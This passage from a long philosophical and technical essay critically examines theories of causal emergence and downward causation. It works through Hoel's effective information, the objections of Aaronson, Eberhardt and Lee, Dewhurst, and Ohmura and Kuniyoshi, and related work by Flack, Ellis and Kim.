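In other systems, changing the weights on the micro interventions puts the macro level below the micro level. One example is the earlier three-state system, in which state 2 moves to state 1 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 otherwise. By the 2013 standard, grouping states 1 and 2 gives 0.76 bits, compared with 0.73 at the micro level. But with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the micro level has 0.81 bits, which is more than the grouping has.

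A grouping can therefore show causal emergence by the 2013 standard only if its groups differ in size. When all groups are the same size, equal weights on the micro states produce equal weights on the macro states, and the inequality rules out a gain. Suppose a more detailed description of the four-state system divides state 4 into three states that move at random among themselves. The micro level now has log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit, so the causal emergence disappears, even though the macro level works as before.

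Enlarging one group has the opposite effect. Hoel showed in 2017 that if all states but one move at random among themselves, the micro level's EI approaches zero as their number grows, reaching about 0.011 bits with 1,000 states, while the macro level's stays at 1 bit. Hoel took this as evidence of how large causal emergence can be. But the low micro figure is unsurprising if an experimenter uses all 1,000 states equally often, because only one trial in a thousand then starts in the state that behaves differently.

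The weights matter even more for claims about downward causation. Yang and colleagues, who also set macro states equally often, define a version of EI that measures the effect of the present macro state on the complete next micro state. In the four-state system, this is 1 bit, compared with 0.811 bits from micro to micro, so the present macro state appears to influence the next micro state more than the present micro state does. But when the two values are calculated from the same trials, both are 1 bit.

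### Hoel's reply

Hoel's *A primer on causal emergence* (2021) answers that the equal weights work like a randomized trial and were never meant to describe how often anything happens. Suppose a faulty bulb lights up 80% of the time when its switch is up and never when the switch is down. Setting the switch to each position equally often gives an EI of 0.61 bits. Leaving the switch up nearly all year would not change the wiring, so it should not change a measure of the wiring. For Hoel, each level has its own list of possible interventions, and a fair test of that level tries them all equally often.

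Hoel then argues that if macro weights had to come from equal micro weights, nobody could measure the connection between a switch and a bulb without counting the arrangements of atoms that correspond to "up" and "down". If a perfect switch had 999 such arrangements for "up" and one for "down", its score would fall from 1 bit to 0.011, even though it worked just as well. This is Hoel's strongest argument, and *Quantifying emergent complexity* repeats it in support of the revised theory.

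But the argument only counts against taking the weights from the micro level. One could instead give "up" and "down" equal weights and analyze those same trials at both levels. The switch and the micro description would then both have a full bit. Hoel rejects this option too, arguing that it means "intervening on the microscale as if it were a macroscale". That seems wrong, because how often an experimenter sets the system to state 4 doesn't affect whether state 4 is a micro state.

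Hoel also considers macro models that leave something out. Suppose the micro model has elements A, B, C and D, and the macro model omits D. Hoel thinks that matching the interventions would force the micro model to omit D too, so it would no longer be the micro model. Aaronson's rule allows D to stay, because adding up the micro probabilities over the states of D gives the weights for A, B and C.

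In the comments under Aaronson's post, Hoel also denied any conflict with the data processing inequality. He argued that a good code gets more information through a noisy channel, and nobody thinks Shannon's theorem violates the inequality. He is right, because coding changes the inputs, while the inequality compares descriptions of the same inputs. But a sender who thinks only in micro states can also choose the inputs the code uses. Aaronson replied that the inequality assumes the macro weights are derived from the micro ones, and that Hoel rejects this assumption "for reasons that still don't entirely make sense to me".

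James Lee asked in the same discussion which future event anyone could predict better from the macro description. No such event exists, because the micro state determines the macro state. Hoel can accept this, since EI is meant to measure causal influence, not prediction. But the matched trials above are interventions, so the complaint that Aaronson has confused causation with observed frequencies does not apply to them.

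Hoel concedes in his primer that critics would do better to ask why anyone should trust EI in particular. Nobody has proved that it is the only correct measure of causation, and another measure might not show the effect at all.

### Interventions that could mean several things

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to the weights within groups as well as those between them. An old example from the study of causal models is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which in the example prevents it. The instruction "raise total cholesterol by ten units" is therefore ambiguous, because its effect on the heart depends on which type goes up.

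Hoel's macro interventions can be ambiguous in the same way. In the earlier example, where state 1 never changes and state 2 always moves to state 3, the group (1,2) has a 50% chance of persisting only because Hoel's rule uses the two states equally often. If the experimenter used state 1 nine times out of ten, the chance would be 90%. The rule always produces a number, but nothing about the system makes that number more correct than the others.

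A reviewer points out in the published reviews of Eberhardt and Lee's paper that averaging over different responses is often harmless. Patients in a drug trial can respond differently and still have a meaningful average response to the drug. Averaging becomes a problem when "the drug" is two different drugs, because the result then depends on which one the doctor gives. Causal models normally assume that a variable's value has the same effect regardless of how the variable came to have it.

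Another reviewer was less convinced by the cholesterol example, arguing that joining two states with opposite effects should lower EI, so a search for the highest EI would not select that grouping. This is a fair reply when the effects cancel, but the grouping with the highest EI can still join states whose effects differ less sharply. In the three-state system above, it joins a state that always stays in the group with one that stays 80% of the time.

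Eberhardt and Lee's other main objection is that Hoel's rules can give different models depending on whether a modeller groups the states before or after skipping intermediate time steps. That is why the macro model of the group (1,2) gets the second step wrong. They trace both problems to Hoel's averaging and to a uniform distribution that is "extraneous to the system under investigation".

Neither problem affects the four-state system. The three states in its large group always stay in that group, so the macro intervention has only one possible macro result, and the two operations give the same answer in either order. A rule that accepts only closed groupings would therefore answer most of this criticism but not Aaronson's, because the weights between groups would still produce the extra 0.189 bits.

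The reviewer who doubted the cholesterol example also suggested a compromise about those weights. The reviewer accepted using equal weights at each level, but thought the results apply only when one cares about a mechanism in itself, regardless of what the system actually does. For studying a working brain, the reviewer preferred measures that use its real activity, such as those of Rosas's group or of Barnett and Seth. This advice is sensible, but it does not show that an advantage obtained with two sets of weights belongs to the mechanism.

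### Causal explanation or causal power

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst accepts Hoel's mathematics but questions its interpretation. *Causal emergence from effective information* (Dewhurst, 2021) concludes that the theory supports only "epistemic" emergence, which concerns what people can explain or predict and adds nothing new to the world. An earlier version, *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), develops the argument in detail.

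Hoel treats a cause as anything one can intervene on to change an effect, an approach associated with Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. Dewhurst thinks this approach was built to explain how scientists find and use causes, so it is poorly suited to showing that a higher level has causal powers of its own. A high macro EI shows that interventions described in macro terms have more dependable results, but this may mean only that the macro description gives better causal explanations.

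Dewhurst adds that macro interventions are "fat-handed", meaning that they change more than one variable at a time. Because the macro state supervenes on the micro state, an experimenter cannot set one without setting the other. Dewhurst argues that if the macro intervention released extra causal power, the micro level should show a corresponding increase, because it has just undergone the same intervention.

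The matched calculation confirms this, since the micro level shows the increase from 0.811 bits to 1 when measured on the same trials as the macro experiment. The two experimenters could press the same buttons and see the same results, differing only in how they recorded them.

Dewhurst still finds value in the theory, and compares it with Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns". In the version Dewhurst takes from James Ladyman and Don Ross, a pattern is real if it supports predictions and describes some structure more efficiently than a complete list of details would. Whether a description is more efficient is an objective matter, so these patterns do not depend only on the observer. On this view, EI helps to identify systems best studied at a higher level.

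Dewhurst acknowledges that this conclusion depends on what causation is. If causation is nothing more than patterns of dependence, a stronger macro cause might just mean a better macro pattern. But someone who accepts that view still has to decide which trials reveal the pattern, so Aaronson's argument is still needed. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* links the two arguments, noting that there is no empirical reason to prefer a uniform distribution to any other.

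### A dozen measures of causation

If the macro advantage were a quirk of EI, it should disappear under other measures. Renzo Comolatti and Hoel tested this in *Consilience in Causation* (2025), using twelve measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields. Several turned out to be the same measure under different names. Three quantities that Pearl proposed, for example, reduce under certain conditions to the measures of Ellery Eells, David Lewis and Patricia Cheng.

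Most of the measures combine a few probabilities. Let s be the probability of the effect given the cause, let a be its probability when some other cause occurs instead, and let r be its overall probability.

| Measure | Strength of the cause |
|---|---|
| Hume's constant conjunction, as a covariance | P(c) × (1 − P(c)) × (s − a) |
| Eells | s − a |
| Suppes | s − r |
| Cheng | (s − a) / (1 − a) |
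| Lewis | (s − a) / s |
| Good | log₂ [(1 − a) / (1 − s)] |
| Effect information | log₂ (s / r) |

EI is the effect information averaged over all transitions. Comolatti and Hoel also tested a version of Lewis's measure that considers only the most similar alternative to the cause, and a "bit-flip" measure of how much the outcome changes when one element of the system flips.

Both a and r depend on how common the alternative causes are, so each measure needs a set of weights. Comolatti and Hoel used three:

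- the *observational* distribution, meaning the system's own long-run frequencies
- the *maximum-entropy* distribution, which gives all states equal weight
- a *local* distribution, which gives equal weight to states similar to the actual one.

For the state 001, the local distribution might include 001 and the three states that differ from it by one digit.

They acknowledge that equal weights have drawbacks. Suppose a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies. It would have lived if the friend had watered it, but also if the Queen of England had. Giving every intervention the same weight makes the Queen as responsible as the friend. They think this problem is manageable when a modeller has already narrowed the options sensibly, for example to the states of a small circuit, but they prefer local interventions as a compromise.

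Comolatti and Hoel's main test system has 16 micro states in two groups of eight, and it always jumps from one group to the other. The macro level therefore alternates predictably between two states, whatever happens inside the groups. They varied how random the micro transitions were and how often different states led to the same successor. They also tried groups of unequal size and small networks of noisy logic gates.

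Every measure showed causal emergence in some cases. The gains were larger when the micro level was noisier or more degenerate, and most common for weak, low-probability transitions. The exception was EI under the observational distribution, where some individual transitions showed a gain but the average did not. Under that distribution, EI is ordinary mutual information and its weights agree across the levels, which is the case Aaronson's argument covers. An earlier version, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, says this was already known and credits Aaronson with raising it as a criticism.

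Comolatti and Hoel reply that mutual information is a poor measure of causation. If each element in a ring copies the one before it and all start in the same state, nothing changes, so the mutual information in the observed data is zero even though every element controls the next. They are right about observed data, but Aaronson only demands that the weights agree between the two levels. An experimenter can meet this demand by setting the ring's elements at random and using the same trials for both levels.

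### Why the other measures rise

The gains under other measures show that a macro advantage can arise without unequal weighting. We need a worked case to see what else can produce one. The arithmetic here applies Comolatti and Hoel's definitions but is not quoted from them.

When the 16-state system is at its noisiest, each state moves to each of the eight states in the other group with probability 1/8. Equal weights on the 16 micro states give equal weights on the two groups, so the weighting is consistent across levels. Mutual information is 1 bit at both levels. On Eells's measure, however, a step from a micro state to one in the other group scores 1/8 − 7/120 ≈ 0.07, while the step from one group to the other scores 1.

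The scores differ partly because the micro score measures the chance of reaching one exact state, while the macro score measures the chance of reaching any of eight. If the cause is still the exact micro state but the effect is the whole opposite group, s rises to 1. Seven of the 15 other micro states also lead to that group, so a is 7/15 and the score is 0.53.

The rest of the difference comes from which states count as alternatives to the cause. The micro calculation includes the seven other states in the cause's group, while the macro calculation counts all eight as one cause. If the alternatives come only from the other group, *a* falls to zero and the exact micro state also scores 1. The macro advantage therefore disappears when both levels use the same effect and the same alternatives.

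The macro scores still have some value. An effect seldom requires one exact micro state, so there is a good case for citing the group as the cause, just as List and Menzies cite the red of the matador's cape rather than its crimson. But that case depends on which alternatives count as relevant, and it doesn't require the group to have any influence that its members lack.

The agreement among a dozen measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Comolatti and Hoel attribute it to nearly all the measures being built from sufficiency and necessity, so the measures don't provide independent evidence. The main test system also makes agreement more likely, because its macro level is perfectly reliable by construction. Any measure that falls when transitions become noisier will tend to favour that macro level over a noisy micro level. The logic-gate networks are a better test in this respect,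 because noise affects their macro level too. Most of the measures showed emergence in those networks, either on average or for single transitions.

### The revised theory and the number of states

Hoel's revised theory scores each scale by determinism minus degeneracy, without multiplying by the size term log₂ n. *Quantifying emergent complexity* presents this as an answer to critics of the uniform distribution. For the system of eight states in two classes, Hoel uses the stationary distribution at both levels, so each macro state's weight is the sum of its micro states' weights, and the score still rises at the macro level.

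That meets Aaronson's condition, but Hoel's definitions also reveal where the rise comes from. The deduction is simple, though Hoel does not make it in discussing the example. Both determinism and degeneracy contain a division by log₂ n, so for any weights

CP = [H(E) − H(E|C)] / log₂ n = I(C;E) / log₂ n.

If the weights match, the numerator cannot be larger at the macro level, so any gain must come from the denominator, which shrinks because the macro level has fewer states. In Hoel's example, the numerator is 1 bit at both levels, and CP rises from 1/3 to 1 because the denominator falls from log₂ 8 to log₂ 2.

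The same formula separates the two sources of gain in the four-state system:

| Weights | Micro CP | Macro CP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at each level, as Hoel recommends | 0.406 | 1 | 0.594 |
| Equal micro states, used at both levels | 0.406 | 0.811 | 0.406 |
| Equal macro states, used at both levels | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Between two thirds and five sixths of Hoel's gain remains when the weights match, and all of that remainder comes from dividing by a smaller log₂ n. Hoel also allows CP to be defined as sufficiency plus necessity minus 1, which involves no such division. This formula is identical to Eells's measure, so the gain in a single transition has the same sources on both.

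Dividing by log₂ n turns an amount of information into a fraction of the most that a system with n states could have, which is a reasonable way to compare reliability across systems of different sizes. But the fraction also depends on how much irrelevant detail a description contains. Suppose each position of a perfect switch corresponds to 512 micro states, and the system moves at random among those belonging to its current position. With 1,024 micro states in all, the micro CP is 1/10, while the macro CP is 1. Describing each position with only two micro states would raise the micro CP to 1/2 and lower the causal emergence from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the switch works equally well in both cases.

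Hoel could say that this is what error correction means, since the macro scale removes distinctions that make no difference to what happens next. That is a good answer as a guide to choosing a model, but it is much less convincing as an account of causal power, because describing the same switch in more detail increases the "contribution" of its macro scale without changing what the switch can do.

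## The objection that a summary of parts is not a whole

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi doubt that macro states of the kind Hoel describes could act on a system's parts at all. They would still object even if every dispute about weights and normalization were settled in Hoel's favor and everyone agreed that macro states can be stronger causes than micro states.

### Two kinds of hierarchy

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2024), in *Formulation of downward causation in the brain*, start from a distinction they credit to Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the biologist who founded general system theory. In a structural hierarchy, each level is a whole made up of parts from the level below, with no extra material needed. Molecules make up cells, cells make up tissues, and tissues make up organs. In a functional hierarchy, one level controls another, and the two are different things, as when the motor cortex controls a muscle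 or a program stored in a read-only memory chip controls a processor.

The brain has both kinds of relation. It is structurally related to the neurons that make it up, while the visual areas at the back and the prefrontal cortex at the front are lower and higher levels of a functional hierarchy. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi distinguish the two by asking whether the higher and lower levels share the same physical entities. They compare this distinction to the difference between an inner voice and a conversation with somebody else.

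Self-causation, in which a whole acts on the things that compose it, is puzzling, unlike control in a functional hierarchy, where one object acts on another. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi insist on self-causation because of a trilemma. Suppose a decision is a macro state of a network of neurons, and it is meant to make a muscle outside the network contract. If the decision doesn't change those neurons, either it has no effect on the muscle, which makes it an epiphenomenon, or it affects the muscle without going through the neurons, which Ohmura and Kuniyoshi call an "uncanny" remote effect. The remaining option is that the decision changes the neurons that compose it.

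The trilemma leaves out a fourth option, that the decision *is* a pattern of firing among those neurons. It would then reach the muscle by the usual route, without having to change its own neurons first. Anyone who identifies mental states with neural states can say this, so the trilemma works only against people who, like Sperry, think the mind is something more than neural states.

The strongest form of this objection to Hoel and Rosas is that anyone can calculate a macro state in their models from the micro state, and the macro state never alters the transition matrix. Sperry thought that the mind controls brain cells, but in these models the macro state is more like a running total of what the cells are doing anyway. Sperry also used "emergent" in the sense of the philosopher C. D. Broad, for properties that nobody could deduce from the parts, whereas a count of firing neurons follows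 from the parts by definition.

This argument combines four claims: the macro state is only a summary, the hierarchy is therefore functional rather than structural, the models contain no modules, and the micro mechanism never changes. Some of these claims are stronger than others, so each needs to be assessed separately.

### What a summary consists of

Hoel and Rosas would both agree that their macro states are summaries in this broad sense, but that doesn't make the hierarchy functional. When six neurons out of ten are firing, the count of six is a state of those ten neurons. A functional hierarchy needs a separate object, such as an eleventh neuron that registers something about the count by firing whenever at least six of the ten do.

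A state of a system is different from a record of that state somewhere else, though the two are easy to confuse. In the macaque study by Rosas's group, a decoder calculated the macro feature outside the monkey's brain. But that feature, a weighted combination of 64 channels, was also a property of the activity under the electrodes, whether or not anyone calculated it. Two computer examples show a similar difference. Jansma and Hoel describe one machine at the levels of its circuitry and its software, so the two levels share all their physical entities. In Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's example, the read-only memory is a different component from the processor it controls.

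The critics need a further premise to reach their conclusion, perhaps that a quantity calculated from the parts is not a thing made of them and so cannot be a whole. A count is not a whole, but the whole in this example is the group of ten neurons. The count is one of the group's states, and causes are normally states or changes of state. The premise would also rule out Sperry's own example of the rolling wheel, since anyone who knows the positions of its molecules can calculate how far it has turned.

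Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's later papers make this objection harder to defend. In their 2025 paper on epiphenomenalism, they call the higher level of their own model "coarse-grained" and say it shares its physical entities with the level below. In *Causal Stance* (2026), they treat supervenience itself as a relation between a whole and its parts. Hoel's macro states supervene on micro states, so on this view their relation to those micro states is also one of whole to parts.

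The critics now argue instead that a coarse-grained state cannot affect the lower level if the lower level determines it, so a genuine higher-level cause must have some independence. This is a serious demand about what determines the macro state. Classifying the hierarchy as functional does not support that demand, because the classification concerns what the macro state is made of.

### Parts and modules

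Much of the work criticized for lacking modules does include them. Hoel's 2013 paper modeled a ring of AND gates that worked in three pairs and a set of nine neuron-like elements in three groups. The black boxes of Marshall and colleagues also consist of specific micro elements.

*Intrinsic units* gives an especially clear example with four units, A, B, C and D, each either on or off. If all four are off, A has a 0.05 chance of being on at the next step. That chance rises by 0.1 if B is on, by 0.01 if A itself is on, and by 0.8 if C and D are both on. B responds to C and D in the same way, and C and D respond in the same way to A and B. The natural macro units are therefore the pairs AB and CD, each of which mostly turns on when both members of the other pair are on. These pairs are modules in any ordinary sense, with named members and specified connections.

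The method has also been applied to real molecules. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports that Klein and colleagues analyzed protein interaction networks from more than 1,800 species and found less noise and degeneracy at the macro scale.

The objection is more justified for systems that Hoel presents only as a list of states. The four-state example does not specify what the system is made of. Grouping three of its states does not produce a whole with three parts, because a system is in only one state at a time. The objection has become more relevant as Hoel has come to rely on such lists.

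Rosas's systems have explicit parts from the start, such as birds, grid cells or recording channels. Some also pass the critics' test of shared entities. For example, when the parity of A and B sets the next value of A, the cause is a state of the pair and the effect is a change in one member.

But the 2020 definition does not require this overlap. Suppose the parity of A and B instead sets a third bit, C. Rosas and colleagues still count this as downward causation because C is part of the three-bit system, even though it is not part of the pair that affects it. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi are right that the definition covers effects on external elements as well as effects of a whole on its parts. Adding a requirement that the feature depend on the part it affects would separate the two cases.

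### A mechanism that never changes

The charge about the fixed mechanism is stronger, although critics can easily overstate it. Parts can still change state under a fixed transition matrix. In the XOR system, A switches between 0 and 1 many times while the gate's rule stays the same. A muscle also contracts without acquiring a new mechanism, and Sperry's account leaves the physics and chemistry of each cell unchanged. If changing a part's state is enough for downward causation, a fixed mechanism does not rule it out.

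Ohmura and Kuniyoshi want more than that. They think of neurons as systems that can alter their own synapses, so for them the important changes are in how a neuron responds, not just in whether it is firing. They point out that some synaptic changes take only milliseconds to seconds.

As with the Hopfield network, a modeller can respond by counting the synapses as part of the micro state. A small example shows how this works. Take two neurons, A and B, and a synapse, w, each with a value of 0 or 1. They change at every step as follows:

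- A keeps its value if w is 0 and reverses it if w is 1.
- B takes a random value, like a coin flip.
- w takes the value of A XOR B.

The parity of the two neurons sets the synapse, which determines the rule A follows next. An observer who records only the neurons finds that a macro feature keeps changing A's mechanism. If the observer also records the synapse's state, w, the system has eight states and one fixed transition matrix.

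Rosas's measure can detect this. If all eight states are equally likely, they stay equally likely at later steps. The parity gives 1 bit of information about the next value of w, while A, B and w each give none alone. Δ is therefore 1 bit, which indicates downward causation on the synapse. So the mathematics can represent a summary that changes a mechanism, provided the modeller includes the mechanism among the parts.

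Ohmura and Kuniyoshi could reply that a fixed eight-state matrix still determines everything. But they accept that when their own model is translated into the language of physics, physical states alone determine all changes in physical states. If that is compatible with a whole changing its parts, then so is a fixed matrix for the enlarged system.

A narrower criticism is correct. The examples in Hoel's 2013 paper and Rosas's 2020 paper omit the variables that would have to change if a whole reorganized its parts. The logic gates do not learn, and the simulated birds always follow the same three rules. Positive results in such systems cannot show that a macro state reshapes a mechanism, because the models keep their mechanisms fixed.

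### Measuring emergence before and after learning

Systems that learn seem able to fill this gap. Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) studied conditioning in models of gene regulatory networks, in which genes raise or lower one another's activity. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* cites their work as evidence that such networks develop causal emergence in response to learning.

Gene networks are a poor test of this charge because they can learn without being rewired. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* explains that a network's activity changes after repeated exposure to a stimulus, and that certain further stimuli can erase the resulting memory while leaving all the connections in place. Training therefore seems to change the network's state, moving it into a different pattern of activity under the same wiring, which is the kind of process that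 the critics say the models already cover.

Erasing a memory also does not remove the increase in causal emergence that came with training. The preprint interprets this as a kind of ratchet and reports that networks with more causal emergence tend to learn better. But if the increase outlasts the memory, causal emergence cannot simply measure what the network currently remembers.

Neural networks make a better test because their connections can change. In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026) used a "reservoir", a network of artificial neurons whose internal connections stay fixed during training. Training adjusts only a set of readout weights, which combine the activity of all the neurons into a forecast. They based the internal connections on a map of 100 regions of the human cortex,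 made from scans of 100 people. The task was to predict the course of six chaotic systems, including the Lorenz attractor, a simple set of equations from weather research.

The macro feature was the forecast, the parts were the individual neurons, and the measure was Ψ. In one experiment, Tolle and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the network's settings, running 10 populations of 100 networks for 3,000 generations. Selecting for accurate forecasts also raised Ψ, and selecting for high Ψ improved accuracy, apart from some brief setbacks. In another experiment, they trained one network on between 10 and 2,000 time steps of data and found that more data made emergence more likely.

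They also tested 4,000 networks with random settings. Forecasts with a positive Ψ usually succeeded, with a median probability of success above 0.8 in each of the six environments. But some networks forecast well without showing emergence, so a positive Ψ was not always necessary for success.

This is good evidence that emergence, as Rosas measures it, goes along with useful computation, but it does not show a whole changing its parts. During training, an ordinary regression sets the readout weights. During evolution, a separate program uses each network's score to change its settings. When that score is Ψ, a measure of the whole network affects how the network develops, but only through that external program, which makes this a functional hierarchy by the critics' test.

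The forecasting stage comes closer to what they want. After training, Tolle and colleagues let the network run for 1,000 steps, using each forecast as the next input, so a weighted sum of all the neurons acts on those same neurons at every step. But the sum changes only the neurons' activity, because all the weights are now fixed, and it reaches them through a separate output layer.

Other studies of learning report different changes in emergence. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Ψ falls and then rises as the networks learn. The same pattern appears in recordings from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus of rats over eight training sessions. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence in Active Inference* (2026) compares trained and untrained artificial agents and divides their emergence into components.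 Training cut the downward-causation component by about two-thirds. The decoupling component rose by 0.64 to an average of 0.12 and was positive in 22 of 30 runs.

That fall in the downward component is a reason to doubt that the component indicates a whole reorganizing its parts, because agents had less of it after learning had reorganized their parts. The comparison covers agents only before and after training, so it does not show what happened during training.

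*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* does follow the process over time. Emergence and reward moved together over training as a whole, but hardly at all from one step to the next. The paper says its results cannot establish whether emergence drives learning, and proposes manipulating emergence directly to find out.

None of these before-and-after comparisons shows that a macro state changed the mechanism. Each measurement takes a mechanism as given, so a pair of measurements shows only that the mechanism and the amount of emergence both changed. To answer the critics, researchers would have to include the learning rule in the model and test whether it responds to the macro feature. The toy example with the synapse has this form, but none of these studies does the equivalent for a network that learns.

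### Ellis's examples

The cosmologist George Ellis has long defended downward causation with real biological cases. In *Top-down causation and emergence*, he starts from the fact that many lower-level states can realize the same higher-level function, and so form an equivalence class. He then identifies five kinds of top-down influence: algorithms, feedback control with fixed goals, adaptive selection, feedback control with adaptable goals, and intelligent choice.

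Ellis's *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020) discusses an athlete who leaves the blocks when the starting gun fires. As a result, ATP molecules, which supply energy to the muscles, move differently than they otherwise would have. Ellis also cites the control of heart rate. One of Ellis's colleagues accepts that such downward causation occurs but thinks that low-level physics could describe all of it.

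Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's objection to these examples is almost the opposite of their objection to Hoel. Ellis's mechanisms clearly affect the lower level, and adaptive selection can even change which components a system has. But the cause often seems to be a different object from the thing it affects. For example, a gun is not part of an athlete, and a motor cortex is not part of a leg muscle. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi therefore use Ellis's term "top-down causation" for control within functional hierarchies, which they regard as commonplace.

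The complaint is fair when the cause is in one organ and the effect is in another, but whether it applies depends on where one locates the cause. The athlete as a whole, for example, does contain the ATP molecules. Heart rate is a clearer example. When nerves from the brainstem slow the heart, the controller is separate from what it controls. But within a single pacemaker cell, the membrane voltage opens and closes channels, and the currents through those channels change the voltage. The cell contains both the cause and the effect, so the test gives a different result for a process that helps produce the same heartbeat.

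Ellis also concedes that if nothing changes at either level, the initial lower-level state is enough to predict what happens at both. This supports the charge about fixed mechanisms, and it means that Ellis's case for downward causation depends on systems whose structure or circumstances change.

In *A Simple Hierarchical Causality Primer*, Gebbie (2026) formalizes this line of thought. Gebbie separates the map that produces a macro description, the lower level's transition rules, and a constraint by which something at the higher level limits which of those rules the lower level can follow. Only the constraint counts as top-down causation. Two micro states can have the same macro description but face different constraints, so Gebbie argues that aggregation alone is never enough for top-down causation.

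A stock market index summarizes thousands of prices, and calculating it does not affect any trader. But if the exchange stops trading whenever the index falls by a set amount, the index helps determine what traders can do. The complaint that a macro state is "only a summary" is therefore better put as the claim that the state's value has no way to affect the parts. But Gebbie's scheme also allows the constraint to come from a separate institution, such as a regulator, so it doesn't require the shared physical entities that Ohmura and Kuniyoshi insist on.

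### When the parts do the summarizing

Years before Ohmura and Kuniyoshi raised their objection, Jessica Flack had described systems whose parts produce the summary themselves and act on it. In *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (2017), she calls this endogenous coarse-graining, in contrast to coarse-graining that scientists impose from outside.

Flack's main example is power in a group of macaques. The monkeys fight often, and one fight is an unreliable guide to who is stronger. When one monkey has lost enough fights to another, it begins to signal subordination to that monkey at peaceful moments. The signal summarizes their history of fights, so neither needs to remember them all. Each monkey seems to keep rough track of how many signals it receives and from whom. From this it can estimate its own power, which Flack defines as how much the group agrees that it can win fights.

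Power changes much more slowly than the fights that produce it, so it is a better guide to the future, and the monkeys adjust their behaviour to it. Those that give the signal spend more time near the monkeys that receive it than they would otherwise. The most powerful monkeys are rarely challenged, so they can break up other monkeys' fights, which would normally be dangerous.

Flack distinguishes a weak form of downward causation from a strong one. In the weak form, at least some members of the group adjust their behaviour to an estimate of a collective property, even if the estimate is wrong. The strong form has five conditions:

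- The property predicts the future state of the system.
- It withstands small disturbances.
- Nearly all the members use estimates of it to make decisions.
- Their estimates largely agree.
- As the estimates converge, the mutual information between individual behaviour and the collective property increases.

Flack also suggests testing whether a new level is forming by tracking I(S;M|E), the information that the collective property S and the individuals' behaviour M share once the state of the environment E is known. An increase over time would suggest that the group is organizing itself around the property and not just responding to its surroundings.

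The macaque example meets most of the critics' charges. Power is a summary, but the monkeys that estimate it and respond to it also make up the group, so the hierarchy is structural. The parts are individual animals that learn, so they do not follow a fixed rule. Flack also invokes no mysterious force, since the monkeys are "doing the work" by responding to patterns they perceive. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi make a similar point when they criticize Kim for overlooking the possibility that micro-level systems could regulate themselves by observing macro-level information. It is hard to see how they can welcome that mechanism and also reject a macro state simply for being a summary.

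The example also gives a practical way to sort the earlier cases, by whether anything in the system responds to the macro-level property. Nothing in the four-state system responds to the boundary between states 1 to 3 and state 4 as such, and nothing responds to the parity of two coins on a table. In the XOR system, the gate responds to parity and passes the result back to one of the two bits.

Flack deliberately leaves open whether this concept meets strict definitions of causation, and there is room for doubt. The direct cause of a change in a monkey's behaviour is its own estimate, which is a state of one brain, and so of one part. In the weak form, a monkey that overrates its standing will act on the mistake, whatever the rest of the group thinks. In the strong form, the estimates largely match the actual consensus, so a change in the consensus would normally change how the monkeys behave.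 Even then, the consensus reaches each monkey only through signals from other individual monkeys, so a reductionist can follow every step from one animal to the next.

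## Whether a whole can be manipulated separately from its parts

An experimenter tests whether something is a cause by changing it and observing what happens. Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether the consensus about a macaque's power affects the group. That consensus consists of what individual monkeys think of one another, so the experimenter can change it only by changing some of the monkeys, and those changes might explain everything that follows. The same problem arises for any macro state that is a function of the micro state. For example, raising the number of firing neurons from six to seven requires making a silent neuron fire.

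If no experiment can change the whole without changing its parts, it is hard to say what distinguishes a macro state that is a cause from one that only redescribes the causes. The answer depends partly on when the whole is supposed to act.

### Acting at once and acting later

In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) finds nothing odd in downward causation as such. A one-kilogram vase falls from a window and scatters the air molecules in its path. None of its parts has that mass, so the whole has causal powers that none of its parts has. The air molecules are not parts of the vase, whereas in what Kim calls "reflexive" downward causation, a whole acts on its own constituents, as when an eddy sweeps along the water molecules that compose it.

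Suppose the eddy makes a molecule circle at the same moment that the molecule's circling helps make up the eddy. Kim's principle is that an object can use the powers a property gives it only if it already has the property. A molecule still acquiring its circular motion cannot yet contribute to an eddy, so there is no eddy to set it in motion. Kim admits that someone could reject the principle and accept causal circles, but he thinks the principle is plausible.

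The circularity disappears if the whole affects its parts only after a delay. A flying bird's state at one moment, including the position and motion of its tail, helps determine where the tail will be a second later, but that later position is not part of the earlier state. Kim compares this to walking to the kitchen, which takes all of one's organs along, and finds such cases not mysterious, but also not remarkable. Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, also sees no problem with time-delayed downward causation.

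Hoel and Rosas both measure relations between a present state and a later one, so the circularity objection does not apply to them. But Kim also applies the exclusion argument to cases where the effect comes later. He adds that the state of the whole cannot be a link between the earlier state of the parts and the later effect, because the parts make up that state and do not cause it. In *Emergence and Reflexive Downward Causation*, Symons (2002) replies by characterizing emergent properties by how structural relations affect the causal powers of the constituents. However, Kim already includes the relations among the parts in the base, so a reductionist can accept those effects too.

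### What an intervention has to leave alone

Several philosophers hoped that experiments could show what the whole adds. They relied on Woodward's theory of causation, which in its 2003 version defines a direct cause relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while the experimenter holds every other variable in the set fixed. An intervention has to meet four conditions:

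- It causes the change in X.
- It overrides the usual causes of X.
- It affects Y only by way of X.
- It is statistically independent of any cause of Y that works by a route other than X.

Pushing a barometer's needle can meet these conditions, and no storm follows. Lowering the air pressure also moves the needle, but it is not an intervention on the needle with respect to the storm, because it affects the weather independently of the needle.

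Baumgartner (2009) applied the definition literally to macro states in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*. As before, M is the decision to raise an arm, P is the underlying state of the nerve cells, and N is the later movement.

1. M causes N only if an intervention on M with respect to N is possible.
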